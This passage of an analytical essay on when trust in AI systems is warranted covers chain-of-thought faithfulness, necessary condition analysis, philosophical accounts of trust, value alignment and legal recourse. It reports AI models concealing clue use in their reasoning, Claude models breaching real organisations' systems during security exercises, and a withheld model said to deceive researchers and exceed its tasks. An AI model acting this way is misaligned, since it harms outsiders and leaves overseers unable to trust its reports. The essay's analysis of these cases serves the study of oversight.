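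Some of this apparent concealment may be coincidence. Gema and colleagues ran every scenario with clues to each of two opposing views, so a model that ignored the clue and picked a side would match it about half the time. They reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model did not commit to a position without the clue. The exact rates also depend on which model does the grading, although the main differences held with a second grader. The results are still worrying for anyone who wants to monitor agents by reading their reasoning, because agents get much of their information from tools.

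*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a failure that is easier to miss. It tested three models, including the rather old GPT-4o, on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source text. In 65% of its reasoning on one set of sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and departed from the source without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, with 81% of its reasoning classified as faithful.

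Claude gave a reason for the departure, so its stated reasoning may have been accurate. But that reasoning would have looked responsible to a monitor who had not seen the original instruction. Even accurate reasoning can therefore mislead someone who doesn't know the contract.

Stated reasoning seems to be more dependable when a model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises two studies that support this, several that found inaccurate reasoning, and one that found models still writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. A long calculation plausibly depends on its written steps, because an early mistake will usually spoil the result. But a preference for the user's politics can affect an answer without any written steps. A worrying statement in a model's reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence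 of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Why a survey cannot settle the question

Some researchers have tried to measure directly whether transparency is necessary for trust. They use necessary condition analysis to look for evidence that high trust never occurs without at least some transparency. Ordinary regression can show that people who find a system more transparent trust it more on average, but this doesn't establish that trust requires transparency.

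Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How does NCA work?* explains the procedure. Researchers draw a scatter plot with the possible condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If transparency is necessary for high trust, there should be no points in the upper left corner, where trust is high but transparency is low. A ceiling line separates this empty corner from the points, and the effect size is

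d = empty area above the ceiling line ÷ total area where points could fall.

Suppose people rate both transparency and trust from 1 to 7, and nobody who rates transparency below 3 rates trust above 5. On a plot of the two ratings, the total area is 6 × 6 = 36 and the empty corner is 2 × 2 = 4, so the effect size d is 4/36, or about 0.11. The *NCA Calculator* from ERIM, the university's management research institute, classifies an effect between 0.1 and 0.3 as medium.

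Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Schewe (2024), in *Sufficient vs. Necessary*, used this method to study trust in AI-based systems at work. Their sample of 978 covered two scenarios, one with an automated process and one in which the AI assisted people. They found that each of several dimensions of transparency increased trust and was necessary for it. They conclude that establishing trust is "fundamentally unachievable" without certain minimum levels of transparency.

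Even if this is right, it shows only that transparency is psychologically necessary. The vertical axis measures how much people trust a system, and the plot doesn't record whether the system deserves that trust. If someone replaced a good system with a bad one but left people's impressions unchanged, every point would stay where it was. The study therefore can't show that opaque systems fail to keep their contracts, or that nobody could have good grounds for trusting one. The result may still matter to a company whose staff refuse to use an excellent but opaque system.

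An empty corner may not show even psychological necessity. In *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, Feraco (2026) simulated data in which two variables were correlated but neither was necessary for the other, and the method still found effects. With a correlation of about 0.4, the average effect size was 0.20 in samples of 250 and 0.17 in samples of 10,000, because larger samples are more likely to include a few people in the corner. In another simulation, increasing the number of answer options on a questionnaire from four to seven raised the average effect from 0.08 to 0.165, enough to turn a small effect into a medium one without any change in the underlying relationship.

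A strict claim of necessity also fails if even one person trusts a system highly without finding it transparent. Some researchers therefore claim only that an outcome typically doesn't occur without the condition, and remove unusual cases. *Must-have, or maybe not?*, by Becker, Richter and colleagues, describes a study of sustainable clothing that found an effect only after deleting nine of its 833 respondents. Deleting them can be reasonable if they answered carelessly, but it assumes that they were not real counterexamples.

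The direction of cause and effect also matters. ERIM's *Chapter 2 Theory*, part of an online guide to the method, warns that an empty corner could mean that the outcome is sufficient to produce the condition. For instance, people might judge a system to be transparent because they already trust it. The guide also recommends trying to imagine cases in which the outcome occurs without the condition, which is easy for trust and transparency. According to Shen, heart patients often check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker, but gradually learn to trust it as it keeps working.

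## When a system's values matter

Writers disagree about whether trusting an AI system requires value alignment. A heart patient might ask whether her surgeon wishes her well, but she trusts her pacemaker without asking that. AI systems seem to fall somewhere between the two.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "alignment", which Manzini and colleagues, for example, use for both benevolence and integrity. Philosophers of trust have described at least four things that might make a competent person trustworthy, and an AI system could have some without the others.

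### Four accounts of a good motive

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight, and her subscription to an AI assistant runs out while the assistant is halfway through rebooking her. Each of the four accounts has a different explanation for why the assistant might or might not finish.

On Baier's account, trust relies on goodwill. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper to guard against poisoned food because he cares about his profits, but they may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while this doesn't reduce his profits. An assistant with goodwill would finish the rebooking because the traveller would otherwise be stranded, and it might also warn her about a storm she hadn't asked about. If goodwill requires feelings, there is little evidence that AI systems have it. But a system could have a thinner version, in which it gives weight to her welfare as an end in itself when choosing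 what to do. Protecting her when this brought no reward would be good evidence of such goodwill, for instance if the system recommended a rival company's better service. Friendly language is poor evidence because, as Manzini and colleagues point out, human-like behaviour encourages people to believe that an assistant shares their interests, whether or not it does.

Russell Hardin bases trust on the other person's interest in keeping the relationship going. He writes, in a passage quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, that "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". An assistant with only this motive would abandon the traveller, because the relationship is already over. Karen Jones's draft paper *From Trust to Trustworthiness* uses one of Hardin's own examples to argue against him. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, a merchant and an army officer profit together from army funds.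 When the officer's posting ends, the merchant keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they had an arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone can keep a relationship going without serving all the interests that matter to the other person. A system trained to maximise the time people spend using it might have something like Hardin's motive. Evidence for this would be that it served people well only when doing so made them more likely to come back. Developers more obviously have the motive, since they lose money when customers leave.

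Katherine Hawley thought that trust depends on commitment, whatever the motive. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work, and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but doesn't trust her to bring lunch, because she hasn't committed to doing so. An assistant can write "I'll get you home tonight", but it is doubtful whether this commits it to anything. The company behind it can make commitments, although Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups. Bennett (2023) answers her in *Trusting groups* with his own commitments account. Researchers can at least test whether a system does what it has undertaken to do. They can get it to agree to a limit, then make the task easier to finish by breaking that limit. However, if the contract includes everything the system has undertaken to do, keeping its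 commitments is the same as keeping the contract, so this version of alignment is not a separate condition.

On Jones's own account, a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act, one that other reasons don't easily outweigh. An assistant like this would finish the rebooking because the traveller is counting on it. It would not necessarily mention the storm, and Jones warns that people who are too quick to think others are counting on them become meddlesome. She excludes fear as a motive because a frightened person is responding to the threat of punishment and would stop if the threat disappeared.

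This suggests two experiments on an AI system. In the first, researchers could keep the rewards and penalties fixed and vary whether anyone depends on the result. A responsive system would take more care when someone does. In the second, they could remove the penalties while someone still depends on the result. A responsive system would take just as much care as before. A system could pass both tests without feeling anything. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, denies that trust has to involve this kind of responsiveness.

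The definition of value alignment used so far is looser than most of these accounts, because it concerns what a system's choices aim at and not why. The assistant is aligned with the traveller if its choices aim at getting her home, whatever the reason. Jones objects to accounts of trustworthiness that accept any motive strong enough to make someone do what they are trusted to do. She argues that fear, habit and vanity have too little in common for a concept covering all of them to explain anything. Someone deciding whether to use the assistant doesn't need a concept that explains human cooperation, but she does need to know when the assistant's aims might change. Its motive, or whatever plays that role, helps to predict this. If the assistant had the motive Hardin describes, the traveller whose subscription has run out would be right to worry.

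### The argument for alignment, and three tests

The case for making alignment a necessary condition can be put like this:

1. Trust in a system for a task is warranted only if the system will keep its contract.
2. A competent system is able to keep its contract, but it is usually also able to break it.
3. Which of these it does depends on what its choices aim at.
4. Therefore, except by luck, a competent system will keep its contract only if its choices aim at what the contract asks for.

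A device like a thermometer is a counterexample to the general claim, because competence is enough to warrant trust in it. A parent may use its reading to decide whether to take a child to hospital, so she is vulnerable to its errors. But it makes no choices, and premise 3 doesn't apply to it. The parent could rely on it just as well if it were accurate by accident, so it doesn't need to be aligned even in the sense that its designers wanted accurate readings.

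A financial adviser does make choices. Suppose a client has $50,000 in cash and owes $50,000 at 6% interest. She could repay the loan and save $3,000 a year. Or she could invest the cash in a fund that she expects to earn 5% a year, pay her adviser a 1% fee, and keep $2,000. The adviser earns $500 a year if she invests and nothing if she repays the loan. He may know that investing would leave her $1,000 a year worse off, and making him better at finance would not remove his reason to recommend investing.

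The adviser's general character matters less, though, than whether he aims to serve the client's interests on the questions she asks him. Several motives could lead him to do that. If she has already decided to invest and is choosing between two funds that pay him the same fee, he has no financial reason to mislead her. If she pays him by the hour for all his advice, he might serve her well without caring about her.

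Suppose a prisoner hates a woman and knows the combination to her safe. All he can do is pass her a number. If she tries a wrong number, nothing happens, and she can try again. She has good reason to use whatever number opens the safe, even though the prisoner would harm her if he could.

A defender of the alignment condition can reply that the woman doesn't trust the prisoner. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* reports Hardin's view that trust doesn't apply when one person holds a gun to another's head, and something similar seems true here. The prisoner can't hurt the woman, so she isn't vulnerable to him in the way trust requires. If the safe contained medicine she needed within the hour, she would be vulnerable, because he could waste her time with wrong numbers, and his hostility would matter again. The prisoner example therefore shows that relying on someone's answer doesn't require alignment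 when a check removes the danger. The thermometer is a better counterexample to the claim about trust, because the parent is vulnerable.

The check also works because only one combination opens the safe. If the woman asked a hostile engineer for a bridge design that met a list of requirements, he could choose the design most likely to fail in a way the list didn't mention, and it might still pass all her checks.

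### Tools, assistants and the people behind them

Shen would treat AI systems more like the thermometer. He compares AI to a double-edged sword, which has no moral responsibility of its own. Questions about values arise when one person uses a system that another person or company controls, and he calls trust in this situation human-AI-human trust. A country may trust that another country's nuclear weapons work as advertised without trusting how that country will use them. Similarly, a developer may believe a product is accurate and fair, and so let it act with little supervision. A user who agrees it is accurate but doubts it is fair might want more supervision, but she can only accept the product as it is or not use it.

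Winikoff treats value-based reasoning as optional, but as noted earlier, this doesn't make alignment optional.

Manzini and colleagues think alignment matters more as assistants gain agency, by which they mean the ability to carry out a series of actions towards a broad goal without a person specifying each one. An assistant asked to organise a birthday party might choose a venue and pay for it from the user's bank account. The user's goals leave many such choices open. The developer's interests may differ from the user's, and the developer usually knows much more about what the assistant optimises for.

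Shen's distinction works well for an assistant that favours hotels that have paid its developer. The assistant is doing what the developer wants, so the user should direct her distrust at the developer. The distinction works less well when an assistant does something that neither the user nor the developer wanted, as can happen when training rewards the wrong behaviour. Nobody's bad intentions explain that failure. Shen can still say that the system broke its contract, because he allows contracts to cover ethical behaviour. The disagreement is then partly about words, but separating failures of aim from failures of ability is useful because they have different remedies. Greater capability should help a system that books the wrong hotel because it misreads dates, but it may only make a system with the wrong aim better at achieving that aim.

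Users also need evidence about the developer, and statements of good intentions provide little. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that such statements signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them also tend to behave ethically. She evaluates signals by how hard they are to fake and how much a company must give up to send them. A careless company can publish ethical principles as easily as a careful one, but a company with something to hide takes a greater risk by opening its records to outside investigators. Signals that require large sacrifices have a different problem, because companies that send them may fall behind their competitors.

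### Discretion, stakes and detection

The three test cases suggest that the importance of alignment depends on how much discretion a system has, how much harm its choices can do, and how likely people are to catch or undo that harm. As a rough model,

expected loss from misalignment = number of choices × share of choices that go against the user × average harm × share of harm that nobody catches or undoes.

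Suppose an assistant makes 20 choices when booking a trip, and 10% of them favour a company that has paid its developer (all figures here are invented). Each biased choice costs the user $30, and she notices and reverses half of them, so she loses 20 × 0.1 × $30 × 0.5 = $30. Another assistant makes 200 choices about her savings, and 10% of them go against her interests. Each of those costs her $300, and she reverses only a tenth of them, so she loses 200 × 0.1 × $300 × 0.9 = $5,400. The two assistants are equally misaligned, but it may still be sensible to use the first.

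The loss is zero if any factor is zero. That happens with the thermometer, because it makes no choices, and with the woman with the safe, because she catches every wrong number before it can harm her, as long as she has time. None of the factors is zero for the adviser.

The model is too optimistic in treating the share of harm that people catch as fixed, because a misaligned system may choose the harms that people are least likely to notice. Suppose a client would catch 90% of an adviser's honest mistakes. If the adviser gives self-serving advice only on questions the client can't check, the client may catch none of it. A good record of catching accidental errors is therefore weak evidence that someone would catch deliberate ones.

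Even simple tasks can involve more discretion than they seem. A reader of Baier's paper suggested that a child trusted to post a letter has no discretion. Baier replied that life is full of surprises. On Inauguration Day in Washington, for example, the authorities sealed the mailboxes for security, so a child sent to post a letter would have had to decide what to do instead. It is also not obvious how a trustworthy person should use discretion. In *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, Shemmer (2024) considers five standards for using it and rejects four.

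People can reduce some of these risks without changing a system's aims. Manzini and colleagues suggest that an agent could pause periodically so that the user can review and authorise its actions, or that developers could prevent it from taking certain actions. Pauses make people more likely to catch harm, and bans reduce the agent's discretion. Both also make the agent less useful. For example, an assistant that needs approval for every step saves its user little work. Economists have proved theorems about how much freedom to give an agent whose aims differ from one's own.

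Manzini and colleagues describe a view on which people who can't judge another party's motives should rely on assurances instead of trust, especially when the two sides' interests may conflict. A lion is in this position in an Aesop fable that Pope quotes. When an eagle proposes an alliance, the lion asks for a guarantee of good faith, since the eagle can fly away from the bargain whenever it likes. For an AI system, these assurances would have to cover the choices its user can't review.

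### Four intrusions during security tests

Two cases from 2026 show what can go wrong when a system is competent. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, and the instructions didn't specify which systems they were allowed to target.

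Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

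Incompetence is probably not the whole explanation for why one model, Claude Mythos 5, failed to recognise the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the task, so the model seems to have been able to interpret them correctly. Researchers also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but its actions didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous.

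The other cases are less clear. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it seems to have been careless about permission rather than indifferent to it. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

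These incidents also expose a gap in the four accounts of good motives, which all describe how someone treats the person relying on them. The models were pursuing the task they had been given, and the organisations they harmed weren't relying on them. An assistant could have goodwill towards its user and still harm strangers on her behalf. For alignment to rule this out, the contract has to include what the system owes to outsiders. The instructions in these cases didn't cover that, and the models had wide discretion over actions that could do serious harm. Anthropic also didn't discover one January incident until August.

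Anthropic's findings also limit what one should conclude. It found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It had switched off the safeguards that its released products have, as is standard in such tests, and it thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious, though this assessment does not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs in a simulated version of its incident, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the setting really was a simulation. It was also assessing its own products, and has commissioned the evaluation organisation METR to investigate independently.

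Anthropic's pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. None of them had included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

In the second case, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that the model fell short in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

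Gangwar notes that people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at working without human help. In the rough model above, such an improvement makes misalignment more harmful. A system that works alone for longer makes more choices that nobody reviews, and if it also deceives people, they catch less of the harm. A weaker model with the same tendencies might have been safer to use because people would have supervised it more closely. These press reports don't show how often the model misbehaved, so they can't establish how large the risk was.

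The decision also provides some evidence about OpenAI. Shelving a model that is nearly ready for release is expensive, so by Rosenstock's criteria it is a better signal than a statement of principles. But a company that mainly feared lawsuits or bad publicity would do the same. Telling these motives apart would require knowing what OpenAI does about faults that outsiders are unlikely to discover.

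## Whether trust requires recourse

Even a competent system with good aims will sometimes harm someone who relies on it. Winikoff lists recourse for such people as one of his prerequisites for trust, while other writers imply that people with enough recourse do not need to trust.

### Four kinds of recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, so that she can drive to a well-paid job and support her family. If a bank's software turns her down, recourse could mean any of four things:

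- Compensation: the bank pays her for the harm that a wrong refusal caused.
- Reversal: the bank withdraws the refusal and lends her the money.
- A right to contest: she can argue that the refusal was wrong, before someone with the power to change it.
- An achievable change: she can do something, such as paying off a debt, that will get her approved next time.

Contesting a decision is a procedure that may lead to compensation, reversal, or neither. An achievable change can help the person who was refused even if the refusal was correct.

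What she needs depends on why the software refused her. If her file records a default that never happened, she needs to contest the decision, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call an appeal. If she did default, an appeal will fail, and it would help her more to know what to change. They suggest that a refusal letter should cover both cases by describing a profile the model would have approved, telling her how to appeal if she already fits it, and otherwise giving her a date by which to make the changes. The date matters because models change. A student might spend a year raising his grades to the cutoff for a computer science course and then find that the cutoff has risen.

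Computer scientists often use "recourse" for achievable changes alone. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that she can act on, such as her debts but not her age. They study models that add up weighted facts about an applicant and approve anyone whose total is high enough. To find the easiest change for a given applicant, they solve

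minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

Here x describes the applicant, a is a change to that description, and A(x) is the set of changes open to her. The condition f(x + a) = +1 means the model would approve her after the change. In one hypothetical case, an applicant could get approved by cutting her credit cards from five to three or her debt from $3,250 to $1,000. If no change in A(x) works, the model will refuse her for as long as the bank uses it.

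Competence doesn't guarantee this kind of recourse. Ustun and colleagues construct a case in which the most accurate possible classifier approves only people who have every feature on a list, so anyone who lacks a feature she can't change will never qualify. Transparency doesn't guarantee it either, because reading the whole model would only show such a person that she can't qualify.

A lender may be able to offer recourse with very little loss of accuracy, though. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data about 30,000 credit card customers, varying how heavily the training penalised models for using many features. This barely affected the error rate, but the heavier penalties left some people with no achievable change that would get them approved, and nearly doubled the change the typical remaining person had to make. One cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever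 defaulted. If the lender recorded only recent defaults, people could eventually qualify.

An achievable change can also be bad for the lender. König (2021) argues that recourse should improve the actual outcome as well as the model's prediction of it. Suppose closing two credit cards gets people approved without making them more likely to repay. The bank will probably notice the extra defaults and change its model, and closing two cards will then no longer help applicants get approved.

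### Safety net or substitute

Winikoff's argument for recourse is short:

1. Every system will sometimes fail, even if its developers follow the best possible practices.
2. Recourse gives people a way to recover from the failures.
3. Therefore people can appropriately trust a system only if they have recourse.

He is mainly thinking of compensation, which need not come from a lawsuit. New Zealand, for example, has a national scheme that insures all residents and visitors against personal injury, and he suggests something similar could cover people injured by autonomous vehicles.

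The premises show that recourse is useful, but Winikoff's conclusion also depends on the false claim that nobody should accept a risk of failure without a way to recover from it. A walker who relies on a weather forecast may get soaked, and nobody will compensate her. She still has good reason to use the forecast if it is usually right and getting wet does her little harm.

Many philosophers would object that recourse isn't part of trust. O'Neill (2002) writes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that the more people monitor and constrain someone, perhaps beyond some threshold, the less they trust him. On this view, an applicant who can sue the bank has a substitute for trusting it.

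However, a right to compensation isn't the kind of guarantee that O'Neill seems to mean. A guarantee that a system will work removes the risk of failure, while compensation only reduces the loss when the system fails. Compensation rarely covers the whole loss, so the person remains somewhat vulnerable and still has to decide whether relying on the system is sensible. O'Neill also thinks that all guarantees are incomplete and must in the end rest on trust, as when someone who counts on being able to sue trusts the courts.

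An experiment on trust between people shows how compensation and trustworthiness can vary independently. In *Improving Outcomes in the Trust Game*, Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues (2017) paired players in Oman, the United States and Vietnam. In the American version, the first player could end the game, which gave both players $10, or trust the second player. The second player could then reward her trust, which gave them each $15, or betray it, which gave him $25 and her $5.

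Before deciding, the first player could add $5 to one of the payoffs. She could insure herself by raising her own payoff after a betrayal to $10, or she could offer the second player a $5 bonus for rewarding her trust. About two-thirds of first players chose insurance. Second players were about three times as likely to reward trust with the bonus as with insurance, but still only about half did.

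A first player who trusted after offering a bonus therefore earned about $10 on average (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5). An insured player earned about $10.80 if about one in six second players rewarded her trust (1/6 × 15 + 5/6 × 10). So insured players did slightly better, even though they relied on people who were much less likely to deserve their trust. But the insurance money came from the experiment, not from the player who betrayed the trust. A developer that has to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to prevent that harm, so liability may make AI systems more trustworthy in a way that this insurance could not.

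### A patient and a loan applicant

A pacemaker patient depends on a device whose failure could kill her. She can't contest a missed heartbeat, no court can reverse it, and any compensation might go to her family after her death. A surgeon could replace a faulty device, but only if someone noticed the fault in time.

If a pacemaker patient's country abolished the right to sue tomorrow, her pacemaker would work exactly as before, and its record would be just as good. Her trust in it would still be warranted, so warranted trust does not always require a right to compensation. Over time, though, manufacturers might spend less on preventing faults, and there would be no court cases to bring the faults to light. Patients might then have less reason to trust the next generation of pacemakers.

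The bank chose the software, but the loan applicant has to live with its decisions. She needs to know whether she can trust the bank's lending process with her plans, and the software's accuracy doesn't settle this. Software that is right about 98% of applicants may still refuse her every time she applies if her file contains someone else's default. A right to contest the decision would let her correct the file.

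If the bank owes its applicants decisions based on their real histories, and some of its files contain errors, it can't keep that contract without a way to correct the errors. Recourse is then part of what makes the lending process trustworthy, although it doesn't affect the quality of the software. The view that recourse replaces trust also fits this case badly, because the applicant's right to correct her file is one of her reasons for trusting the bank.

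Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call recourse a robust good, meaning that it would protect people in many possible situations as well as the actual one. Someone who knows she could get a bad decision reversed can sensibly make long-term plans. That assurance would not matter much if a bank never made mistakes and approved everyone who needed a loan. But they also argue from dignity that people need to know what would change a decision in order to direct their own lives. That could be a reason to offer recourse even when every refusal is correct.

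They also warn against treating recourse as something each person must pursue alone. In one of their examples, an insurer refuses to pay for a "non-routine" treatment while the patient is on a morphine drip and can't concentrate for more than a few hours a day. A right to contest the refusal is of little use to her unless her family can exercise it for her.

### How recourse changes the odds worth accepting

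Recourse can make it worthwhile to rely on a system that would otherwise fail too often. Suppose a user gains B from a right decision and loses L from a wrong one, and can recover a share r of the loss. If the system is right with probability p, relying on it is worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)(1 − r)L.

If not relying on it is worth nothing, then reliance pays when

p > (1 − r)L / (B + (1 − r)L).

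If a user gains 1 when the system is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, and can recover none of the loss, the system must be right more than 95.2% of the time (20/21) for her to gain on average. If she can recover 90% of the loss, the threshold falls to 66.7% (2/3).

Compensation doesn't necessarily make a system that is right 70% of the time trustworthy. With 90% recovery, its user gains 0.1 per decision on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2). But whoever compensates her pays 18 for each failure, or 5.4 per decision on average, so together they lose 5.3. Compensation moves most of the loss to someone else, while reversal can prevent most of the harm if, for example, the bank catches a wrong refusal the same day and lends the money.

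The formula also leads to bad decisions when r is much lower than it seems. If a pacemaker kills a patient, r is zero for her, no matter what a court awards her family.

The party responsible for a very large loss may be unable to pay for it. A developer with $1 billion that causes $50 billion of harm can pay for at most 2% of it. Even a high rate of recovery can still leave an unacceptable loss. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 20,000, a user who can recover 90% of the loss still needs the system to be right more than 99.95% of the time. The formula also leaves out timing, so a family that gets its savings back after five years in court counts the same as one that had the money all along.

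People don't claim for harms they don't notice. Suppose a system harms 100 people equally, only 20 of them find out and claim, and each of those gets back 90% of the loss. Across everyone harmed, r is then 18%, though it would look like 90% to someone who saw only the claims. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 20, the system has to be right about 94.3% of the time, which is barely easier than with no recourse. The loan applicant may not notice that she was harmed if her refusal letter mentions only a poor credit history and she assumes the letter is correct.

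### What the law offers in late 2026

Product liability law gives some injured people a right to compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. According to Inside Privacy, the revised directive extends to AI and other software and also covers psychological harm. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, for as long as a manufacturer controls the software, it can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update.

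Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August, and Januschewsky reports that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after December 8, so it won't help people harmed by older ones.

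The directive makes it easier to bring a claim about a system that nobody can fully explain. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. But manufacturers have a defence, according to Reed Smith, if they can prove that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland excludes this defence, while Germany mostly keeps it. The defence might matter a good deal for AI systems, which sometimes fail in ways that surprise their developers.

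These rules could help a patient with a new pacemaker but not the loan applicant. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

The applicant has to look to other European laws. Data protection law lets people contest some decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including credit scoring, but not a right to a different decision. However, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2, 2027, and others to August 2, 2028. The right to an explanation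 probably won't be much use until the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left. In October 2026, lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

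In the United States, people who say that AI has harmed them can sue its developer. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) counts more than a dozen private suits against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. Private claimants can win compensation, but their suits are slow and may fail.

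American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but Ustun and colleagues note that these reasons might not include anything the applicant can act on. For example, a lender might cite a past loan default, which the applicant can't change.

State laws on the most advanced AI systems mostly impose safety and reporting duties on developers rather than provide recourse. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar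 on Frontier AI* (2026).

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a list of remedies that includes correcting the error, compensating the victim, punishing those responsible and preventing the failure from happening again. Reports, audits and fines mainly serve the last two purposes. They may make later systems safer, but they don't compensate or reinstate people who have already been harmed.

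Reporting can still help people obtain a remedy under other laws, because a public report might alert them to a harm they hadn't noticed. But the reporting laws concern serious safety incidents at large AI developers, so they would not require a bank to report that its software had mixed up two applicants' files.

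## How strength in one condition offsets weakness in another

A patient may put up with a rude surgeon because his operations go well, but not with one who wants to harm her, because his skill would only make him more dangerous. AI systems also have mixed strengths, so anyone who judges them by a list of conditions has to decide when a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

### Averages, minimums and products

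Suppose an evaluator scores a system from 0 to 1 on each of the five conditions. The system gets 0.95 for competence, 0.9 for predictability, 0.3 for explicable reasoning, 0.9 for value alignment and 0.8 for recourse. Their average is 0.77, their minimum is 0.3, and their product is 0.18.

Averaging is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high score on one condition can make up for a low score on another. Singh and Mayer's scorecard, which adds up answers, works this way. Under a conjunctive rule, every condition has to pass its own threshold, so nothing makes up for a failure. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* seems to imply such a rule by calling its conditions "non-fungible". Using only the lowest score amounts to a conjunctive rule with the same threshold for every condition. Multiplying the scores falls in between, because a high score can make up for a low one but not for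 a zero.

These rules can disagree about which of two systems is better. Compare the system above with one that scores 0.7 on everything:

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The average and the product also depend on how the evaluator lists the conditions. If the evaluator splits competence into accuracy and reliability and gives each 0.95, the uneven system's average rises to 0.80, although the system has not changed. Each added condition that scores below 1 lowers the product, so a system that scores 0.9 on everything gets 0.59 with five conditions and 0.35 with ten.

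If each score is the probability that the system meets that condition, and the conditions are independent, the product is the probability that the system meets all five. If the conditions are not independent, that probability could be anything from 0 to 0.3. It can't be higher than 0.3 because the system can't be more likely to meet all five conditions than to meet the least likely one. It could be 0 because the five probabilities of failure add up to 1.15, which is enough for at least one condition to fail in every case.

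A more basic problem is that all three rules treat the conditions as interchangeable. If the uneven system instead scored 0.9 for explicable reasoning and 0.3 for alignment, its average, minimum and product would stay the same. But a hospital might use a program it can't understand if the program has a long record of good diagnoses, and refuse one that explains itself clearly but probably has the wrong aims.

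### NIST's draft formula

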